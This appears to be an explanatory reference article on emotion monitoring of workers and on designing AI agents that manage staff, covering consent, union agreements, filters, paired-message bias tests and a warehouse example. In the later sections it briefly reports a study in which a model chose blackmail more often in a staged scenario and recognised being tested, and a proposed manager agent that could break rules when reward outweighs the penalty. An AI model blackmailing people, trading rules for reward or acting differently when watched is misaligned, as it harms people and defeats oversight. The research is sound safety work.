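Employers who say that existing law is enough objected to adding more rules before companies had applied the ones they had. They were not necessarily arguing against the EU's ban, which was already part of the AI Act when they tabled the counter-opinion and took effect less than two weeks later. But relying on existing law would leave the ban's gap for text open. IFOW, which sees potential safety benefits in these technologies, found that invasive surveillance often undermines those benefits and called for both new regulation and better design.

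### Can a worker freely agree?

The simplest argument for consent is that adults can decide for themselves, and anyone who dislikes monitoring can work elsewhere. Arnet replies that workers can lose that choice if the labour market is slow, if there is a lack of other local employers, or if monitoring has spread through their industry. By Arnet's figures, 55% of US firms monitor the tone and content of calls or emails, so a call-centre worker who quits over it may well face it again in her next job.

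Employers also point out that they own the computers and the building. Arnet answers that ownership has limits, since people may not booby-trap their own houses, and that workers who have to use the company's laptop have not really agreed to what comes with it.

Even if an employer removed every penalty for refusing emotion monitoring, refusal itself would still reveal a good deal about workers' emotions. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers are in distress. Of the 80 who are well, 72 agree to monitoring because they have nothing to hide, but only five of the 20 in distress agree. Of the 23 who refuse, 15 (65%) are in distress, compared with 20% of the workforce. Distressed workers who realise this may agree just to avoid standing out.

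Each cheerful worker who consents makes it harder for the others to refuse, so consent is less of an individual choice than it seems. It can be free only if the employer can't find out who agreed. This is the case when a worker buys her own smartwatch, or uses a confidential service that tells the employer nothing, not even who has signed up.

Meta's employees won small concessions by objecting together. In April 2026 the company began extensive monitoring of their computer activity to help train AI agents, Arnet reports. After continuing pushback, it introduced some limits, such as 30-minute breaks from surveillance. But if the company can see who takes the breaks, someone who takes many will stand out, just as someone who refuses consent does.

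Some people would let workers hold the data themselves and choose whom to show it to. This protects workers only if employers are banned from asking to see it, because an employer that is allowed to ask will learn something from every refusal.

Workers also need a way to find out what data their employer holds on them. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access for this, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). The article describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute warns that the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

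### Does bargaining work?

Refusing consent can itself reveal something about a worker. A collective agreement avoids this problem because one rule covers everyone. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it, so bargaining has to cover whether to introduce the system and how to design it. American unions can't always demand a say in whether a system is introduced. According to CWA's *Identifying and Addressing AI in the Workplace* (2026), that depends on their contract and on the technology, among other things.

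The most direct evidence that participation helps comes from an OECD laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms, described in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025). The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system that they could alter to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed its design and agreed on a version that they judged would preserve the productivity gains and make the jobs better.

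This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Participants expected these gains based on a simulation, and nobody measured them in a working factory. Milanez asks for larger studies in more sectors and countries. German works councils also have legal rights over workplace technology that most workers elsewhere lack, so managers there have more reason to compromise.

The experiment was not about emotions either. Employers and unions can bargain over the pace of work because a system that sets it can run a little slower. Whether a camera reads faces is closer to a yes-or-no question. There is more room to compromise over who sees the results, how long the company keeps them and how large a team must be before a manager sees its average.

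Other evidence suggests that it matters how much power workers have when the employer consults them. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, reports that in Nordic countries the harms were smaller where workers had substantial influence over company decisions. It also reports that 63% of firms claim to consult workers but mostly consult managers.

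Workers may need knowledge as well as legal rights. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) studied the introduction of an algorithmic management system in Germany. The system concentrated knowledge among fewer people and left workers with less power, even though the managers were not aiming for surveillance. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that unions and works councils need technical support to examine data sources and performance measures, and that an employer's own risk assessment is not enough.

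### What unions have agreed so far

Few agreements deal with AI, and the best-known ones don't mention emotions. In a survey for the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, 20% of 90 trade unionists, mostly from service industries, reported a collective agreement related to AI. The foundation also collected agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management. Of the 30 in its final sample, 22 covered training and only three covered tools for monitoring workers. Half of the sample is Spanish, and it dates from 2023, so newer agreements may well do more.

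Unions' priorities may also be a problem. Only 14% of surveyed unions were bargaining over voice analytics, though another 47% wanted to. Access to employees' emails and messages was the surveillance topic that the most unions (27%) neither bargained over nor wanted to. An AI manager that supervises in writing would rely on that access. The survey predates such managers, and Public Services International's *Digital Bargaining Hub*, a guide for public-service unions, now lists emotion tracking among the tools unions should know about.

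Some clauses in existing agreements would still restrict emotion software. The foundation describes Norway's basic agreement between the main employers' and union confederations. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) describes agreements at Hilfr, a Danish cleaning platform, and at Deutsche Telekom. The EESC's members cite company agreements that limit what employers may do with data.

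| Agreement | What it provides | What it could mean for emotion software |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's basic agreement (2018–2021) | Control measures need a factual justification and must not go further than necessary | The employer would have to show why it needs to know workers' moods |
| Hilfr2, Denmark | The company must explain and justify algorithmic decisions, which workers can contest as labour disputes | A cleaner could challenge a lost job that followed from a mood score |
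| Deutsche Telekom's AI manifesto | AI must not harm employees' safety, health or fundamental rights | Staff could object that the software causes stress or invades privacy |
| Company agreements cited by the EESC | No use of collected information for discipline or dismissal | The employer could keep the scores but not punish anyone with them |

Hilfr2 also gives workers a "digital clubhouse" where they can get advice and discuss their conditions without the employer watching. This could matter a good deal to people who rarely meet their colleagues in person.

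Clauses like these can be enforced. Journalists at POLITICO won an arbitration case after management introduced AI tools without following the safeguards in their contract, according to CWA's *It's in Your Contract*. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most have no such contract to enforce.

Even if more workers joined unions, a majority could still bargain away something that matters mainly to a minority. Suppose an employer offers call centre staff a 3% pay rise in return for emotion scoring. Most of them might reasonably accept, while a colleague with depression or partial facial paralysis would suffer most of the harm. The law already forbids some trades, so a union can't accept locked fire exits in return for higher pay. A ban on emotion scores that reach the employer would work the same way. Unions could still negotiate stricter rules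 and settle questions that a general law answers badly, such as who runs the staff survey and what the company must do when a team reports that it has too much work.

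## How could a managing agent be built to stay within limits?

An employer can best stop a managing agent from misusing workers' feelings by controlling what text it receives, what it can save and which decisions it can make. Telling the agent to ignore mood is much less reliable. Tone can get past any of these limits, so the employer also has to test whether tone changes the agent's decisions. No published test appears to have checked this for rotas or appraisals.

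### What managers and workers asked for

To study agents that imitate a particular manager, Hu and colleagues held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Participants described real occasions when a manager's presence or absence had mattered. They then spent 15 minutes writing a story in which a "clone" had taken the manager's place, and the other participants responded as if they worked there.

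Participants imagined AI clones of managers attending meetings, passing messages up and down the hierarchy, approving routine requests and coaching more staff than one manager could. One worker wanted the agent to help her phrase things when she feared losing control in front of her boss. Others said they would feel unworthy of their manager's time if a clone took over their one-to-one meetings.

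Hu and colleagues grouped the participants' wishes into three design orientations. One was to put workers' needs first, so that the agent saves them effort and doesn't watch them. But participants disagreed about what workers need. A vice-president thought an agent could run all the induction sessions for new staff, while a junior worker said that was exactly when she would want a real person.

Another approach was to build agents that support managers rather than replace them. One manager was comfortable with an agent that clarified what she had already said, but uneasy when it began composing new answers in her name.

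The remaining orientation was graduated autonomy, which participants borrowed from self-driving cars. An employer would decide separately how closely the agent resembles the manager, how often it acts unprompted and what it may do alone. The last of these probably matters most for workers' feelings, because an agent that only sends reminders can do much less with a guess about someone's mood than one that sets the rota.

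Hu and colleagues recommend that employers label the agent's messages, give workers a quick way to reach the human manager, and reserve some conversations for humans, such as performance feedback. They also recommend giving workers a private space to draft emotional messages and a guarantee that they won't be penalized for avoiding the agent.

Such a guarantee may be hard to enforce, since some participants predicted that employers would replace anyone who refused to deal with a clone. Managers and workers attended the same workshops, and participants found it hard to imagine alternatives to the existing hierarchy. Hu and colleagues suggest holding workers-only sessions in future.

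### Predicting feelings without a sensor

An employer can also estimate how someone feels without analysing their face, voice or messages. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, propose "dynamic employee agents", simulated copies of real, consenting employees that leaders would use to see how staff might respond to a planned change.

The employer would give a language model each person's role, reporting line, and questionnaire scores for things like engagement and trust in the team, and could add data from the calendar or Microsoft Teams. If the calendar shows a morning of back-to-back meetings, the model takes that into account when it simulates the employee's afternoon. The simulated employee's engagement, trust and behaviour change over many simulated days. A company could try three ways of introducing an AI tool on the same simulated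 workforce and interview the simulated employees about their reactions.

This could spare real staff a badly planned change. But the system would also hold a daily estimate of how each named employee feels, drawn largely from data that employers often already have. On the Commission's reading, the EU's ban would probably not cover this system, because it uses no biometric data. A manager could use an employee's copy to test several wordings of a request to work on Saturday, then send her the one that worked best. That would be manipulation even though nobody had read her mood that day.

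Vaid and Whillans say that running tests on simulated copies of employees should count as closer to experimenting on the employees themselves than to pure modelling. They would require employers to log every query, allow outside audits, and ask for consent again before using the simulation for a substantially new question. The software itself, not just a written policy, should block the results from reaching performance reviews or disciplinary decisions.

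Those safeguards leave gaps. A block that covered only reviews and disciplinary decisions would not stop the Saturday example, because it would not cover rotas or requests for overtime. Vaid and Whillans acknowledge that the people who consent may trust management more or have safer jobs than the rest, so a policy that suits their copies might fail everyone else. A stricter version would let leaders see only group results, but they could no longer interview individual copies.

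The copies' accuracy is also uncertain, since a language model can write a believable diary for someone whose actual week was quite different. Vaid and Whillans explain how to check the copies against real employees, including whether the copies reproduce the known effects of past changes, but they report no results from such checks.

### Rules, filters and access

The easiest limit to set is an instruction, such as "do not consider the worker's mood", but this may not be enough. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an autonomous manager that divides a project into tasks, assigns them to people and AI agents, and tracks progress while a human supervises from a distance. In the paper's model, some rules must always hold, but the agent's incentive to obey them is a penalty on its reward. An agent that maximises reward could therefore break a rule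 if it gained more by doing so than it lost to the penalty.

Masters and colleagues also tested managers built on GPT-5 in 20 simulated projects. The agents could finish the work, obey the constraints or work quickly, but struggled to do all three together. Newer models would probably do better. But the manager that Masters and colleagues propose can read the team's chat history, so any rule against using workers' moods would have to work every time the agent read a distressed message, whereas an agent without access to the messages couldn't break the rule.

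Another option is to filter what the software says. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, can answer questions about a Teams meeting. According to Microsoft (2024), its German works council objected that these answers could amount to evaluating individual employees or making inferences the data did not support. The council eventually agreed to "conditional tolerance", which let staff use Copilot under restrictions while the council continued its review and Microsoft's engineers worked on its objections.

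Office 365 IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024) describes a setting that makes Copilot decline questions about someone's performance, emotions or personal traits. An administrator had to turn it on. In a forum post with the same title, TonyRedmond (2024) suggested that blocking should be the norm, and someone later asked in a reply what had happened to the feature. Microsoft also refers to a "Workplace Harm filter" in Copilot.

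Filters like these stop a manager from asking who seemed unhappy, but they may not stop the same impression from affecting the answer to "Who should lead the next project?"

### Keeping feelings out of decisions

An employer can remove any field for mood from the staff record. This prevents mood scores and rankings, but an agent that writes free text can still put "not coping" under "scheduling notes". Limiting the agent to fixed entries, such as the date, the request and the outcome, is safer.

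The employer can also keep a wellbeing agent apart from the agent that evaluates staff. Both can run on the same language model if the software gives them separate notes and separate access rights. Information can still leak through the rota. If only the wellbeing agent can mark a shift as "protected", anyone who sees the mark can tell which worker has been talking to it, so the same mark should cover childcare, study and health.

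Separation may improve decisions as well. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and tested them on factual and medical questions. The warmer versions' error rates were about seven percentage points higher on average, and nearly 12 points higher when the user expressed sadness. They were also more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. A managing agent trained this way might tell a tired worker that she still has leave when she doesn't.

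Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that empathy is what makes models less reliable. They found that even training with a neutral tone reduced reliability, and that training on material suited to the task improved both empathy and reliability. If they are right, an agent can be made kinder without becoming less reliable. Either way, an employer that adapts a model to sound kinder should recheck its decisions.

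If employers are banned from asking to see the data, workers could hold it themselves. For example, a worker might keep a sleep diary on her own phone and send the agent only the request "no Fridays in January, please". This arrangement protects her less if the phone belongs to the company.

Deleting conversations after a month makes them less likely to be reused for other purposes, but the worker might later need to prove that she asked for help. Summaries can also outlast the conversations they came from. A sensible compromise is to keep decisions and the reasons for them, delete the conversation, and let the worker save her own copy. Luna's lost handbook at Andon Market shows that the employer also has to store the rules separately from the agent's memory of people.

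### Making decisions open to challenge

The agent should tell workers that it is an AI and what it reads and saves. A single notice on the first day isn't enough if a human manager and an agent later write from the same account. Workers in Hu and colleagues' study worried that they wouldn't know which of the two had sent a message. One manager suggested labels that show how much authority the agent has, so that staff can tell a suggestion from an order.

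When the agent recommends something that could harm a worker, it should give reasons that describe what she did. She can check "You opened the shop 40 minutes late on 3 December" and dispute it, but she can't do much with "You seem disengaged". A reason based on conduct can still be misleading, because the agent may cite the lateness when an irritable message she sent tipped the decision.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) investigates why language models behave as they do, and cautions that many of the resulting explanations are probably partly wrong, even when compelling. It relies instead on editing the prompt and measuring what changes. In one case, renaming two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model described a piece of code correctly, which few people would have guessed from an explanation.

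Human review works better if the reviewer looks at the conduct and writes down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The reviewer also needs a way to add context. Lee and colleagues interviewed bank staff who had to explain automated loan refusals to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. Some knew of good reasons for an exception, such as a bankruptcy caused by medical bills, but the system gave them little chance to add them. A shift leader who has to deliver an agent's warning could end up in the same position.

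Workers also need logs to challenge patterns in an agent's decisions, but a log containing everyone's messages is itself a store of emotional data. Auditors should see the decisions first and open the messages only when they need them.

Finally, the agent needs a route to a trained person when someone may be in danger, which fails if nobody is on call.

### Why tone still gets through

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, registers emotion. They found patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as "sad" or "calm", with separate patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking and those of the other person in the conversation.

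In one experiment, a model read two versions of a user's message. One said things in the user's marriage had been "really good" lately and the other said "really hard", but both then described an anniversary party in identical words. The later stages of the model's processing still differed between the versions during the identical part, and the difference was very pronounced just before the model replied. In another experiment, when a text mentioned someone again, the model's pattern for that person's emotion became active again.

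Such patterns can affect what a model does as well as how it sounds. When Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model chose blackmail more often in a staged scenario. The researchers altered the model's activity directly, so this doesn't show that a sad text message changes a rota. They also stress that the patterns don't imply the model feels anything.

An employer can't stop an agent from registering tone, but it can control what the agent states, stores and acts on. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The model seems to recover emotions by looking back at earlier text, so the software can keep a message's tone from affecting a decision by leaving the message out of the model's input.

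The employer could have one step reply to the worker and a separate step decide on her request without seeing her message. The second step would receive only fixed entries, such as "Worker 14; swap Friday for Wednesday; colleague agrees". If the first step could write freely, it might add "desperate to swap", and her tone could then affect the decision. The worker should be able to include a reason if she wants it considered.

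### Testing with paired messages

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with paired messages, which differ only in their emotional wording. They asked exam-style questions both plainly and with an opening sentence that expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Accuracy usually changed little, even when the emotional wording was stronger, but the effects varied more on questions about social situations.

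That is only mildly reassuring, because a leave request doesn't have one correct answer. Medical advice is a closer comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) kept the clinical facts the same while changing features such as the patient's gender or style of writing, and found that language models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on one task fell from 95% to 74% when messages used colourful language. But the two figures come from different sets of cases, so some of that drop may not be due to tone. Pairing messages that differ only in tone avoids this problem.

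A test of a managing agent could work like this:

1. Take ordinary requests, such as shift swaps, and write a calm and a distressed version of each. If one version says the worker slept for four hours, the other must say so too, because lack of sleep is a fact about her fitness for work.
2. Give each version to a fresh copy of the agent with the same rota and records. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests models for bias in legal cases, uses separate queries in this way so that one version can't influence the answer to the other.
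3. Compare the approvals, the shifts offered and anything the agent saves.
4. Ask the agent for an appraisal of the same worker some simulated weeks later, since a mood that didn't affect the swap could affect the rating.

Suppose the employer tests 400 pairs of requests. The agent approves both versions in 290 pairs and refuses both in 50. It approves only the distressed version in 45 pairs and only the calm version in 15. Distress therefore raises the approval rate by (45 − 15) / 400, or 7.5 percentage points.

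Some of these differences could be chance, because a model may answer the same message differently each time. If tone had no effect, the 60 pairs with different outcomes should split roughly evenly. A standard check is

z = (45 − 15) / √(45 + 15) ≈ 3.9

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tests. The agent is favouring people who express distress over those who keep it to themselves. In appraisals the effect could easily go the other way, so the employer has to check each kind of decision separately. The employer should also check whether the effect differs between groups of workers, since opposite effects can cancel out in the average.

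The agent's replies should differ, because a distressed worker ought to get a kinder answer. The agent fails the test only if the difference also affects the worker's rota, record or rating when the worker hasn't asked for that.

An employer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because an earlier clean result may no longer hold. The messages should look like real ones, so that the model is less likely to recognise the test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail scenario because the finished model too often recognised that it was being tested. Someone independent of the employer, such as an auditor the union trusts, should choose some of the pairs.

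### A worked example: crying before Friday shifts

A warehouse worker texts the agent that schedules her shifts: "I'm exhausted and I've been crying before my Friday shifts." The message is personal, but she chose to send it to the software that can change those shifts.

The agent should reply kindly and ask the worker what would help. It could offer to move this Friday's shift, ask whether something about Fridays is the problem, and give her the name of a person she can talk to. It shouldn't suggest that she is depressed or ask about medication. It should also tell her what information it will save.

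The worker should decide what happens to her rota. If Fridays pay £2 an hour extra, swapping an eight-hour Friday shift would cost her £16 a week, and the agent should tell her so before she agrees. It should also offer her the same number of hours and not quietly mark her as unsuitable for busy shifts. If she is exhausted and due to drive a forklift that day, the agent should take her off driving at once and tell the duty manager that she can't drive today, without mentioning the crying.

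The record should read something like "Moved from Friday to Wednesday at her request until 29 January". Her original message will still be in the chat log, so the employer has to delete it on schedule and limit who can open the log. Otherwise, an appraisal agent with access to the chat history would read about the crying even though the staff record doesn't mention it.

The appraisal should use her work and attendance, and shouldn't count a shift she swapped as an absence. But if she missed two Fridays before she wrote, a strict ban on emotional information would leave those absences unexplained on her record. She should be able to add her reason and have a person consider it, but the agent shouldn't add it for her.

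Her message doesn't by itself show that she is in danger, so the agent should offer to contact someone and let her decide. If she mentions harming herself, it should follow the crisis route. If she says her Friday supervisor shouts at her, the agent should send the complaint to a person other than that supervisor. The employer may also notice that three people have asked to leave the Friday shift this month. That is a good reason to look at staffing, and the employer doesn't need anyone's emotional history to do so.

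Suppose she phones instead and says only, "Could I swap Friday?" Voice software labels her distressed. She hasn't disclosed anything, and the label may be wrong. Even without the legal bans in the EU and, from January, California, the agent would have no good use for the label. It can arrange the swap and ask, as it would ask anyone, whether something is making Fridays difficult. If she then says she has been crying, the agent can respond to her words as it did to the text.

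A worker's wristband might show a fast pulse and little sleep on Thursday nights. The cause could be dread of Friday, a new baby or a late football match. The reading should go only to her, and she can write to the agent if she wants a change. But if a fatigue alarm sounds while she is driving a forklift, it should warn her immediately and stop the work if necessary. Her supervisor needs to know only that she can't drive for now.

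The same principle applies to text that she didn't mean as a disclosure. If she writes "Can't do Friday" three weeks in a row, a language model may well associate the curt wording with low mood. The agent should treat each message as a request about Friday.

### Signals and permitted uses

This table is this reference's own synthesis. It doesn't summarise any law or published standard, and local law may be stricter.

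| Signal | Reply to the worker | Rota | Record and appraisal | Alert to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker says how she feels | Kind reply, offer of help | Changes she agrees to, or urgent safety limits | The change only, unless she asks to add her reason | With her agreement, or without it if someone is in danger |
| Tone suggests a feeling she hasn't stated | Adjust the wording, ask an open question | No use | No use | Only if her words suggest danger |
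| Emotion label from voice or face | No use | No use | No use | No use |
| Stress reading from a wristband | Show it to the wearer only | No use, unless she asks for a change | No use | No use |
| Fatigue alarm during dangerous work | Immediate warning | Pause the dangerous task | Note the pause, not the reading; no use in appraisal | Say only that she can't do the task now |
| Hours, missed breaks, late rota changes | Point out the problem, offer rest | Correct the workload | Use to assess staffing, not the worker's resilience | Tell whoever is responsible for safety |
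| Anonymous survey above a minimum group size | No individual reply | Change the team's workload | Team results only; no use in appraisal | Tell whoever is responsible for safety |
| Feelings predicted by a simulated employee | No use | Group results for planning only | No use | No use |
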